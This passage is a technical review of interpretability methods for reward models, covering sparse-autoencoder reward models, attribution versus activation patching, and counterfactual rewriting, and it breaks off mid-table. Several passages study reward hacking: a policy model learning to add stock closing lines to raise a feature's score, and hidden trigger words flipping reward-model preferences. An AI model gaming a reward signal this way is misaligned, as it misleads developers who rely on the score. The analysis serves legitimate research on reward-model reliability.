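Shuyi Zhang, Wei Shi and their colleagues developed SARM to get more detailed terms without ratings. They first train a TopK SAE on the middle layer of an ordinary Llama-3 language model, using 50 million sequences of web text. They use only the activation at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, whereas most SAEs learn from every token. They hope these features will describe the sentence as a whole.

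They then discard the later layers and put the SAE's encoder in their place, with a linear head on top. The encoder stays frozen while they train the head and the earlier layers on 80,000 preference pairs, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. To score a response, the model computes the features only at the response's last token.

The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the activation has entries, and the number of active features is limited to 3/64 of the number of entries. With 4,096 entries, this gives

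16 × 4,096 = 65,536 features, of which at most 3/64 × 4,096 = 192 are active.

So at most 0.3% of the dictionary contributes to any one score. But 192 terms is still a long list, and a comparison of two responses involves up to 384. If all 192 contributions were equal, the top ten would account for only 5% of the total. The real contributions are no doubt unequal, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many features account for most of a typical score.

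### What the features cost in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, which covers six categories of preference judgment.

| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 |
| SARM-4B, SAE trained on all tokens | 71.5 |
| SARM-4B, randomly initialized encoder | 68.4 |

SARM-4B consists of about half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model plus the encoder, so it did very well for its size. It also beat a 70-billion-parameter reward model (72.2) and GPT-4.1 acting as a judge (72.3). Most of its lead over Skywork comes from Ties, a category of prompts with several correct answers, where SARM scored 79.6 and Skywork 71.7. Averaged over the other five categories, SARM scored 72.4 and Skywork 71.7, and SARM was behind on factuality and safety.

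Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding interpretability doesn't make the reward model worse. Their comparisons don't establish this, because Skywork not only lacks sparse features but also differs from SARM in depth and training. The random encoder is a useful control, but it only shows that a pretrained encoder is better than an untrained one of the same size. To test whether the features make the model worse, we would need a model with no encoder. We could cut the same language model at the same layer, attach an ordinary linear head to the activation, and train on the same pairs.

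The paper's appendix doesn't include this comparison, but it does vary the SAE's layer, dictionary size and sparsity in a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Raising the number of active features from 48 to 240 increased the score only from 62.0 to 62.9, so stricter sparsity seems to lower the score only slightly within that range. The layer mattered much more, with scores of 36.2 at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21. The appendix gives 62.9 for layer 28, the last one, but that row matches the row for the largest dictionary almost exactly in all six categories, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

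### SparseRM

A smaller project, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), includes something close to the missing comparison. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small head. The researchers run chosen and rejected responses through Gemma-2-9B and use an existing SAE to record which features are active at the last token. For each feature, they take the share of chosen responses on which it is active and subtract the share of rejected responses on which it is active. They keep the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones.

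They then take the dot product of the activation with each of these 256 directions, and a small neural network turns the results into a score. The table gives the percentage of preference pairs that this method and three alternatives rank correctly. SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming test safety, and TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
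|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

SparseRM nearly matches the head that reads the whole activation, but its inputs aren't sparse. The dot product with a feature's direction is usually nonzero even when the feature is inactive, because the directions overlap. For example, with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 0) consists entirely of the first feature, but its dot product with the second direction is 1.8. The neural network then combines all 256 inputs nonlinearly, so the score doesn't divide into separate contributions as SARM's does.

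The last row, which uses the actual feature strengths, is about 2 points below the whole activation on every dataset. This gap is probably the best available estimate of how much using sparse features lowers performance, though SARM might lose less because its earlier layers can adapt to the encoder. Random directions did about as well as feature strengths, which suggests that these pairs are fairly easy to tell apart.

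Liu, Li and colleagues also used SparseRM to filter training data. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and they discarded the pairs in which SparseRM ranked the incorrect answer higher. After training on the remaining pairs, the language model scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7% when they filtered with the head that reads the whole activation. They attribute the gain to sparse features generalizing better to the language model's own text. With 1,000 test examples, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance.

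To see what SparseRM relies on, they looked up the published names of its ten leading features for TruthfulQA. They report that four concern the correctness of statements:

- "Concluding or summarizing statements"
- "Negation or disagreement"
- "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling"
- "WRONG, untrue remarks"

Only the last feature is clearly about correctness. The negation feature may be a shortcut, since TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions and answering truthfully often requires denying one.

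### Exact sums, doubtful names

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name SARM's features from the RM-Bench passages that activated them. GPT-4o named feature 60427, which has a positive weight, "Ethical considerations". One of its three example passages warns against asking for sensitive information by email, and another suggests discussing equality and respect. The third, "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", is a stock closing line with no ethical content, but GPT-4o found no clear deviations from the theme. Two of the three example passages for "Guidance and support", another feature with a positive weight, are similar sign-offs.

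Polite refusals often end with an offer of further help, so the "ethical" feature may partly detect that offer. SARM reads the features only at the last token, which makes the closing line especially likely to affect the score. If the line activates the feature, a language model could raise its score by adding the line to every response, much as "Thank you. No problem!" raised scores in Riggs and Brinkmann's experiments. We could test this by adding the line to a few hundred answers about cooking or geometry and recording the feature's strength.

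Another sentence, about making code reusable, appears as an example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". This suggests that at least one of the names is too loose to predict when its feature will be active, though the overlap itself isn't an error, because a text can activate many features.

If we swapped the names of any two features in SARM, every sum would still be correct, so the exact arithmetic is no evidence that the names are accurate. The contributions perfectly predict the effect of setting a feature's strength to zero, but not the effect of deleting the ethical advice from a response, which depends on whether the feature was responding to that advice. SARM's explanations of how changes to the text affect the reward are therefore only as good as the feature names.

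Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, measured how well the features' descriptions fit. They used a different preference dataset and had a language model judge whether each of 200 test examples matched a feature's description. For SARM, the correlation between these judgments and the features' strengths averaged 0.09, compared with 0.01 for a random baseline. A correlation of 0.09 means the description accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a feature's strength. The researchers suspect the correlation is low because the SAE learns its features from general text rather than from preferences.

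This is a poor result for SARM, but it comes from the developers of a competing method. Their model has several reward heads and a router that weights them according to the prompt, and its descriptions reached 0.38. These descriptions are easier to get right because they only need to identify the type of prompt, such as a competition math problem, and not what a head rewards in a response. Wang, Mu and colleagues also measured SARM's accuracy at 75.7%, against 83.5% for a model with one ordinary head. That head used activations from an already trained reward model, so sparse features may not account for the whole gap.

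### A frozen encoder on changing layers

Because the encoder is frozen, each feature remains the same function of the activation. But reward training changes the layers that produce the activation, so the same text can activate different features after training. Training encourages this shift because the loss falls when the activations of chosen responses move toward features with positive weights, whatever those features originally detected. For example, a feature that responded to ethical advice in web text could come to respond to polite closing lines if raters tended to choose responses that had them.

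Zhang and colleagues named the features once reward training was complete, so the names describe the finished model. But features that were clear in the original language model may not remain clear in SARM.

Studies of other models disagree about how large such changes are. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, "effectively collapses" when applied to the model after further training. Even with a penalty that kept the activations close to the originals, the overlap between old and new features was only 0.67. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of features.

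SARM's earlier layers may have changed only a little, because their training was fairly short. To find out, we could run the same texts through the layers before and after reward training and compare the frozen encoder's outputs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies a small Gemma model in roughly this way.

### What raising a weight tests

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust SARM's preferences by changing a weight. They found the feature most closely associated with good responses to safety prompts in RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. The scores of chosen responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the features give precise causal control.

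Part of this result was certain in advance. If we multiply the weight of feature i by a constant c, each score changes by

Δr = (c − 1) · f_i · w_i

which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The scores had to move on texts that activate the feature and nowhere else. What the experiment really tests is where the feature is active, and the answer is encouraging: it is often active on good responses to safety prompts, in a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues did not use to select it.

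The shift in scores doesn't show what in the safety group's responses activates the feature. Many good responses to dangerous requests are refusals, so a feature for the phrase "I can't help with that" would produce the same shift. Increasing its weight would then reward a response that opens with a refusal and goes on to give the instructions. The comparison group is also large and mixed, so its distribution could hide exceptions. If the feature were active on 100 harmless recipes among 5,000 other responses, the recipes' scores would rise too, but the overall distribution would look almost the same. Reading the responses outside the safety group whose scores changed most would be a better test of selectivity.

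### Explaining a different model

The main objection to this approach is that SARM explains its own scores, but we usually want to understand a reward model already in use. Sun and colleagues point out that SARM and SparseRM both require retraining or a new architecture, and that they are meant for building new reward models rather than removing biases from existing ones. Two models can also prefer the same response for different reasons. When OpenAI wanted to know why its reward signal favored "goblin", a SARM trained on similar data might not have favored the word.

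Using SARM itself as the reward model seems practical. Its accuracy is competitive, and its reward training took only about 40 hours on one A100 GPU, plus another 40 on a cheaper GPU for the SAE. It is also easy to adjust. Wang, Mu and colleagues adapted several reward models to particular preferences, such as humor or scientific rigor, using 50 examples each. SARM's average accuracy rose by 15.3 points, from 48.8% to 64.1%. Their own model gained more, but a conventional model with several heads gained only 9.6 points. However, SARM's accuracy fell by 14.6 points when the target was factual accuracy.

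I find the reply convincing for future training runs, but it can't explain a language model that someone has already trained against another reward model. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a language model against SARM, and the reply needs that test. A benchmark's responses are fixed, whereas training pushes a language model toward the easiest way to activate features with positive weights. If feature 60427 responds to both ethical advice and closing lines, the model could learn to add closing lines, which are much easier to produce. The developer would at least be able to see that feature's contribution rising during training, which an ordinary reward model wouldn't show. But judging by the feature's name, the developer might think the responses were becoming more ethical, so someone would still have to read them.

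## Whether an explanation matches the model's computation

SARM's explanations predict exactly how the reward score changes when its features are changed, but they may be wrong about how it changes when the text is edited. We therefore can't say whether an explanation is faithful until we have chosen which kind of change it should account for.

### What an explanation has to predict

Madsen and colleagues build this choice into their definition of faithfulness. We start with a family of interventions. These can be edits to the input, such as masking a word, or changes inside the network, such as weakening a feature. For each intervention, we work out a predicted change in the output, Δ̂, from the explanation alone. Then we carry out the intervention and record the actual change, Δ. The explanation satisfies the condition called agreement if

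|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in the family, where ξ is the tolerance. The definition also has a condition called validity, which requires that the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs or activations.

The Shapley values for "not" and "bad" in the response "not bad" were +1.25 and −0.25. Together they correctly predict that masking both words lowers the score by 1.0. They also predict that masking only "not" lowers it by 1.25, but it actually falls by 3.0, an error of 1.75. The error for masking only "bad" is the same size. Whether these values are faithful therefore depends on which words are masked and how much error we tolerate.

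The right tolerance depends on what we want to know and on the scale of the reward model's scores. If an explanation predicts that one edited response will beat another by 1.0, and each predicted score can be off by up to ξ, the gap can be off by up to 2ξ, so we can be sure of the winner only if ξ is below 0.5. Nadaf found average gaps between paired responses of 4.5 to 9.4 on Skywork but only 0.02 to 0.10 on ArmoRM. A tolerance of 0.5 is therefore fairly strict for Skywork, but so loose for ArmoRM that the prediction that nothing ever changes the score would usually pass. Reporting how much better an explanation does than that trivial prediction would help.

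Validity is harder to satisfy because Madsen and colleagues require the model to have trained on the altered states. They met this condition by training their own language model on text with masked tokens. Ordinary reward models have no such training, and none has trained on activations that a researcher changed by hand. Read strictly, the condition rules out nearly every experiment on existing reward models. A more useful, weaker version requires only that the altered text or activation resemble those the model processes in normal use. This allows changing "1989" to "1987" but not blanking out half the words.

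Madsen and colleagues treat the accuracy of names separately. In their example, a variable named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation may correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, even though the name leaves out the gender information. The rest of this section is mostly about the numbers attached to names, since a good name is of little use if its number is wrong.

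### Splitting the score over the layers

The final activation is the sum of the outputs of all the network's parts, so projecting each output on the reward direction splits the score among them. The only complication is the normalization step before the head. In Llama-based models such as Skywork, it divides the sum by s, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If we fold those weights into the reward direction and call the result w̃, then

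r = (w̃ · o₁ + w̃ · o₂ + … ) / s + b

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the embedding, the attention parts and the MLPs at the last token. Part k contributes w̃ · o_k / s to the score. Its contribution to the gap between two responses is

w̃ · o_k(chosen) / s(chosen) − w̃ · o_k(rejected) / s(rejected).

These differences add up exactly to the gap. Adding them one layer at a time shows how the preference builds through the network. Nadaf did this and found that the running total on Skywork reaches half of the gap only about 90% of the way through the network. On ArmoRM, the halfway point came earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and varied much more between pairs.

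Nadaf leaves s out of the contributions. This doesn't affect the ranking within one response, because s is the same for every part, but it can affect comparisons between responses. For example, an MLP's output might have a raw projection of 10 on both responses, while s is 2 for the chosen one and 2.5 for the rejected one. The MLP then contributes 5 to the chosen response's score and 4 to the rejected one's, even though the raw projections are equal. The paper also describes a check that the contributions plus b match the model's own score to floating-point precision, which shouldn't be possible with s left out.

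### Direct and total effects

Suppose an early component A sets one entry of the residual stream to 2 and writes nothing along the reward direction. A late component B reads that entry, multiplies it by 3, and writes the result, 6, along the reward direction. Nothing else affects the score.

| Component | Contribution to the score | Fall in the score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 |

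A component's contribution measures its direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the final sum. Removing the component and rerunning the rest of the network measures its total effect, which also includes the resulting changes in later components' outputs. All of A's effect is indirect. B has no later components to act through, so its total effect equals its direct effect.

The contributions add up to the score of 6, but the total effects add up to 12 because removing either component breaks the same chain. Total effects are therefore not shares of the score, and ranking components by total effect can give a different order than ranking them by contribution, even if both measures are perfectly accurate.

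A component's total effect can also be smaller than its contribution. For example, a component C after B might write 4 along the reward direction whenever B's output is missing. B would still contribute 6, but removing it would then lower the score only from 6 to 4. C contributes 0 when B's output is present, so it cannot be detected from the contributions.

Activation patching is the usual way to measure total effects. For a preference pair, we run the reward model on both responses and store every component's output. Then we run it on the chosen response again, replace one component's output with the stored output from the rejected response, let the later layers recompute, and record how far the score falls. Nadaf calls this noising. It shows whether the component's normal output was necessary for the high score. Denoising inserts an output from the chosen response into a run on the rejected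 one, and shows whether that output is sufficient to raise the score.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose two components each detect a correct date, and the score rises if either does. Replacing one of them in the chosen response (noising) doesn't change the score, because the other still detects the date. Inserting one of them into the rejected response (denoising) produces the whole gain. Someone who used only noising would wrongly conclude that neither component matters.

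Patching needs a separate run for every component. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models that estimates direct and indirect effects together in one forward and one backward pass. It starts from the output direction for the predicted word and carries it back through the layers, keeping activations and attention weights at their values from the original run. In one test, Jantsch and colleagues used the method to rank the words of film reviews, then measured how a Llama model's prediction changed when they removed the top-ranked words or kept only those. The method scored 30.2 on a combined measure, compared with 11.9 for the next best. On a question-answering dataset, its lead was smaller, at 74.8 to 72.4.

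The method should carry over to reward models, because a reward direction could replace the output direction. But the method would miss component C, because C does nothing on the original run. The tests also remove words by replacing their embeddings with zeros, which raises the same doubts about validity as using any other filler.

### Nadaf's comparison of attribution and patching

Nadaf tested whether contributions predict patching effects in real reward models. He took the first preference pair in each of three categories, computed the contributions of all 64 attention parts and MLPs, and patched each one by noising. For each pair, he calculated the rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the patching effects. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

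| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions (5.60 for the last one, then 1.90 and 0.91). The largest patching effects were at the start of the network (30.31 for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second and 6.09 for the first attention part). On the correctness pair, attention parts in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects, between 13 and 16 points each.

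Nadaf warns on the library's project page that attribution does not reliably predict causal importance, and advises users to confirm important claims by patching. The A and B example is enough to justify this advice. The measured correlations are much weaker evidence than they look, because they come from three pairs per model, one in each category. Nadaf says they should be read as point estimates. Nadaf also describes the correlations there as "never positive", which is true of the two means but not of the individual pairs. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, so 200 pairs would take around 100 hours on one GPU. That is feasible, and it would show whether the negative correlations are typical.

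Another problem with the ArmoRM figures is that Nadaf uses the plain average of the model's 19 rating directions. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, because a gate weights the 19 ratings according to the prompt. If the gate gives most of the weight to safety for a particular prompt, contributions along the average direction may have little relation to the actual score.

### Can compensation explain the result?

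Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that patching a late MLP has little effect because parallel paths compensate for it, whereas later layers can't make up for the loss of an early one. Component C compensated for B in the example, but it could do so only because it came after B, and only the normalization step and the head come after the last MLP.

We can therefore calculate what should happen when we patch the last MLP at the last token. If its output is m₊ on the chosen response and m₋ on the rejected one, replacing the first with the second lowers the score by

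w̃ · (m₊ − m₋) / s

as long as s stays about the same. Apart from the effect of s, this is the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two responses. If 5.60 is that difference, the patching effect should be around 5.60 too, not far below the third-largest effect of 6.09. But Nadaf reports that the late MLPs with the largest contributions had patching effects near zero. Redundancy can't be the reason, at least for the last MLP. A change in s could account for some of the discrepancy, but it would have to cancel the effect almost exactly.

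The 5.60 may be the MLP's contribution to a single response. The library stores the contribution to each response and the difference between them, and the paper doesn't specify which it reports. If the last MLP contributes 5.60 to the chosen response and 5.50 to the rejected one, patching it should change the score by only 0.10, and the two methods agree. This could also explain why Nadaf found the last MLP among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category for both models. An MLP that added about the same amount to every response would rank among the largest contributors without affecting any preference.

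Another possibility is how the library aligns responses of different lengths. It copies activations from the start of the text and stops where the shorter text ends. If the prompt and chosen response total 80 tokens and the prompt and rejected response total 60, the patch covers only the first 60 positions. The last token of the chosen response, from which the head computes the score, keeps its original output. For the last MLP, this makes the patching effect exactly zero, because no later layer can carry the changes at other positions to the last token.

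The same misalignment would favor early layers. A change at an earlier position can reach the last token only through attention in later layers, and there are 31 later layers after the first, one after the second-to-last, and none after the last. So if the chosen response was longer, we would expect large effects in early layers and small ones in late layers, regardless of how the reward model judges responses. If the chosen response was shorter, its last token received an output from somewhere in the middle of the rejected response, which is not a meaningful comparison either. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching*, the documentation for a standard patching tool, notes that it helps a lot if both texts have the same number of tokens.

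The large effects in early layers are also hard to interpret. The first MLP runs after only one attention layer, so its output at each position depends heavily on the word there. Replacing that output throughout the response comes close to replacing the words themselves. A complete replacement would give the chosen response the rejected response's score, lowering it by the gap between the two. The patch lowered the score by 30.31, while the average gap on Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, the patched response scored far below the rejected one. This is probably because the residual stream still contained the embeddings of the original words, so later layers received a mixture of two texts that no real response would produce.

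Nadaf's library includes a check for such cases. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one, adjusting for how much natural activations vary in each direction, and flags any distance above 2. He doesn't report using it in this experiment, and the threshold seems much too low. If activations with 4,096 entries follow a normal distribution, the typical distance for a natural one is the square root of 4,096, or 64, so the check would flag almost everything. A better threshold would be based on the distances of natural activations that weren't used to fit the average.

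I think the experiment shows that the two methods gave very different rankings on these six pairs, but not why. A small test could distinguish between the explanations. It would use two responses with the same number of tokens, such as "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" and the same sentence with 1987, and patch the last MLP at the last token only. If the score doesn't change by the difference in contributions, after allowing for s, the code has an error. If the last layer passes this test, any disagreement in earlier layers would be evidence of indirect effects.

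### What this means for words, probes and features

The experiment compared two ways of ranking layers, so its result may not extend to other explanations. Word attributions such as SHAP come from running the whole network on altered texts, so they already include indirect effects. Their weaknesses are the limits shown by the impossibility theorems and their dependence on the choice of filler.

A probe alone makes no prediction about the score, so patching can contradict it only when someone treats the probe's direction as a reason for the score. Adding such a direction just before the head, as Nadaf apparently did with his concept directions, measures only its direct effect on the score.

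The problem also affects SAE features in earlier layers, because their contributions, f_i(w · d_i), are direct effects too. Like A, such a feature can contribute nothing directly even though the whole score depends on it, and a ranking by w · d_i would place it last. Riggs and Brinkmann avoided this by ablating features and rerunning the model, which let them see that their explanations were incomplete.

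### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A correct prediction about a feature doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the model learned. A good test is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of features from each SAE, and measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activate each feature.

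In the larger models, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. They were close to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random embedding. Heap and colleagues suggest this may be because most words and topics appear rarely in language, and a random network may preserve this pattern well enough for an SAE to find it.

In the random networks, however, a typical feature was active on only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. Several of the features researchers have found in reward models, such as those for pieces of web addresses or for asterisks, are also tied to particular tokens, so an SAE might well find such features in a random network. They are informative about a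 reward model because of their measured effect on its score.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned when to activate them. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a third, called soft-frozen, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. On Gemma-2-2B, soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of feature descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

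These results are less damaging than they first appear, because training can still give a soft-frozen feature a large component in a meaningful direction. A feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that value. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully random directions, one type of SAE explained only 58% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE of the same type. Another type, also with fully random directions, scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 when fully trained. It matched its fully trained version at finding concepts with a single feature, at 0.70. This match is a problem for the test, since a dictionary of 73,728 random directions will contain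 some that happen to fit a given concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, which is used in SARM and in Nadaf's library, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. An SAE is most likely to miss rare properties, such as a particular kind of factual mistake. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, rather than of SAEs themselves.

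Some measures distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly a dictionary's directions cover the activation space. SAEs trained on a small language model showed clear unevenness in all ten layers tested, while SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy stayed close to the theoretical minimum. The comparison involves only one pair of models, and a property of the whole dictionary doesn't show whether a particular feature is genuine.

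Controls matter even more when the reward influences the SAE's training. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a language model's activations during reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. Its features separated the two groups with a score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation. An SAE trained without the reward scored 0.01. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their SAE had fitted the selected data and mostly detected whether a solution looked complete.

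All of these experiments used language models, and nobody appears to have repeated the random-network controls on a reward model. Researchers have run only narrower controls on reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* used a random encoder to test accuracy rather than faithfulness. Sun and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions, which tested the dictionary as a whole but not its individual features.

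*Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closer to testing particular features. The researchers identified SAE features that became too active when a small change to the text flipped a reward model's preference, then compared suppressing those features with making a similar edit to the raw activations. When the change was a hidden trigger word, suppressing the features restored the correct preference in about 95% of cases, while the raw edit did so in 2% or fewer. For paraphrases, the rates were 14% to 49% with feature suppression and 5% to 32% with the raw edit. This shows that SAE features can be more useful than raw activations for such repairs, but not that the selected features worked better than others would have. Suppressing an equal number of random features would test that.

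The same study shows why every such experiment should include an unedited reconstruction. In four runs, suppressing features lowered the RewardBench 2 score of a Skywork model with 4 billion parameters from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%. The scores were nearly the same even though the runs involved different datasets, kinds of change and sets of suppressed features. Most of the damage probably came from replacing the activations with reconstructions, which all four runs did.

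A random-network control for reward models would also need a test that a random dictionary can fail. At the final activation, the score equals the sum of the features' contributions plus the error term for any dictionary, even one made of random directions, so setting a feature's strength to zero always changes the score by exactly the predicted amount. A random dictionary would therefore pass the agreement test perfectly, and so would a dictionary trained on a reward model with random weights. To tell a real dictionary from a random one, we have to use the features' names to predict how edits to the text will change the score, and check whether the real dictionary's predictions are better.

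## From single judgments to general principles

To predict how an edit will change the score of a new response, we need a general statement about the reward model. "The exact day added 0.7 to this response" explains only one answer about the Berlin Wall. For an imaginary reward model, a more useful statement would be "On questions about when something happened, giving the exact day instead of only the year raises the score by 0.5 to 0.9, except when the user asked for a short answer."

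That sentence has the five parts a principle needs: a range of prompts (questions about when something happened), a condition on the response (it gives the exact day), a direction, a size, and the exceptions. With the direction and size, we can work out whether the effect would outweigh, say, a 0.3-point penalty for length. A principle without these parts is hard to test. If it has no range, for example, we can't tell whether an odd result on a recipe counts against it.

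None of the methods so far supplies all five parts. Shapley values give a direction and a size, but only for the words of one response. A concept direction has a single alignment with the reward direction, so it can't represent exceptions. A sparse feature can have a general weight, but we know what activates it only through a name. Editing many responses and rescoring them could supply every part, if someone thinks of the right edit and sorts the results correctly.

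### What an average leaves out

Averaging local explanations, the obvious way to get a general one, can hide how a feature's effect depends on context. Suppose we add an apology to 100 responses and rescore them. The apology raises the score by 1 point in the 50 conversations where the user had correctly pointed out a mistake, and lowers it by 1 point in the other 50, where the user was wrong. The average effect is 0, as it would be if the reward model ignored apologies. If we average the sizes of the effects instead, we get 1, so we can tell that apologies matter but not when they help.

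The actual rule is that an apology adds 1 point if the user was right and subtracts 1 point if the user was wrong. We can find it only by sorting the conversations by who was right, and we can't tell from the 100 numbers that we should. The average also depends on the mix of cases. If the user was right in 80 conversations and wrong in 20, it would be +0.6 for the same reward model.

In a real example, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. On average, a response scored about 0.24 higher under the "white" version of a prompt than under the "black" version. But the difference was 0.331 for responses a language model had written for the white version and 0.153 for those it had written for the black version. We can describe both differences as a constant preference of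 0.242 for the white version, plus a bonus of 0.089 when a response appears under the prompt it was written for. The results for gender had the same pattern.

The average loses the bonus, which affects reinforcement learning by rewarding a language model for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender. It keeps the constant, a prompt offset that cancels in training.

### Measuring an average effect properly

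Even a plain average is hard to measure. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a property as the average of

R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)

where y₁ is a response with the property and y₀ is the same response without it. Comparing different responses instead has the same problem as concept directions, because it mixes in whatever tends to accompany the property.

A language model can write the missing version, but it usually changes other things too. In one example, a film review full of typos starts with a vowel ("It wsa great") and scores −7.6. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points.

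Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel, this time without typos, and it again scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, as expected. When they added more typos to reviews that started with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the property.

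For several leading reward models, comparing different responses gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of comparing different responses.

They also average a property's effect separately over responses that already had it and responses that didn't. The two averages can differ substantially. If the responses in the apology example had apologized exactly when the user was right, the averages would be +1 and −1, and we would have found the rule by luck. Usually, whether a response has a property only roughly indicates whether the property suits the conversation. More data would let us split the cases more finely, and it isn't expensive, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, but it is hard to know which split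 to make.

### Counting flipped preferences

Jiang and colleagues use a different method to get from local to global explanations. They edit one of the two responses in a comparison and check whether the reward model's preference flips, then count the flips over many comparisons.

Each edit targets one of 15 attributes: avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. Jiang and colleagues chose these by asking GPT-4o what might explain the preferences in their test data, grouping similar answers, and comparing the result with attributes from earlier work. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response around those words to make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better.

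The experiments used three small reward models. Two, v1 and v2, have 0.4 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training data. The third, pythia, has 1.4 billion. The comparisons came from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF and from HelpSteer2, which has much longer responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which at least one of the 15 edits flipped the preference. The last two columns count only the comparisons in which this happened for both responses.

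| Dataset | Worsening the chosen response | Improving the rejected response | Both | Both, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmless | 76 | 85 | 69 | 26 |
| HH-RLHF helpful | 81 | 98 | 80 | 21 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83 | 39 | 33 | 4 |

The baseline edits weren't designed to make responses better or worse, so it isn't surprising that they rarely turned a losing response into a winning one. The table mainly shows that the method usually finds something to report, except when it has to improve long responses.

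For the global analysis, Jiang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons from each dataset and kept those on which all three reward models agreed. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of these comparisons in which editing that attribute flips the preference. They ranked the attributes by flip rate for each reward model and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

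| Reward models | Harmless, chosen | Harmless, rejected | Helpful, chosen | Helpful, rejected | HelpSteer2, chosen | HelpSteer2, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
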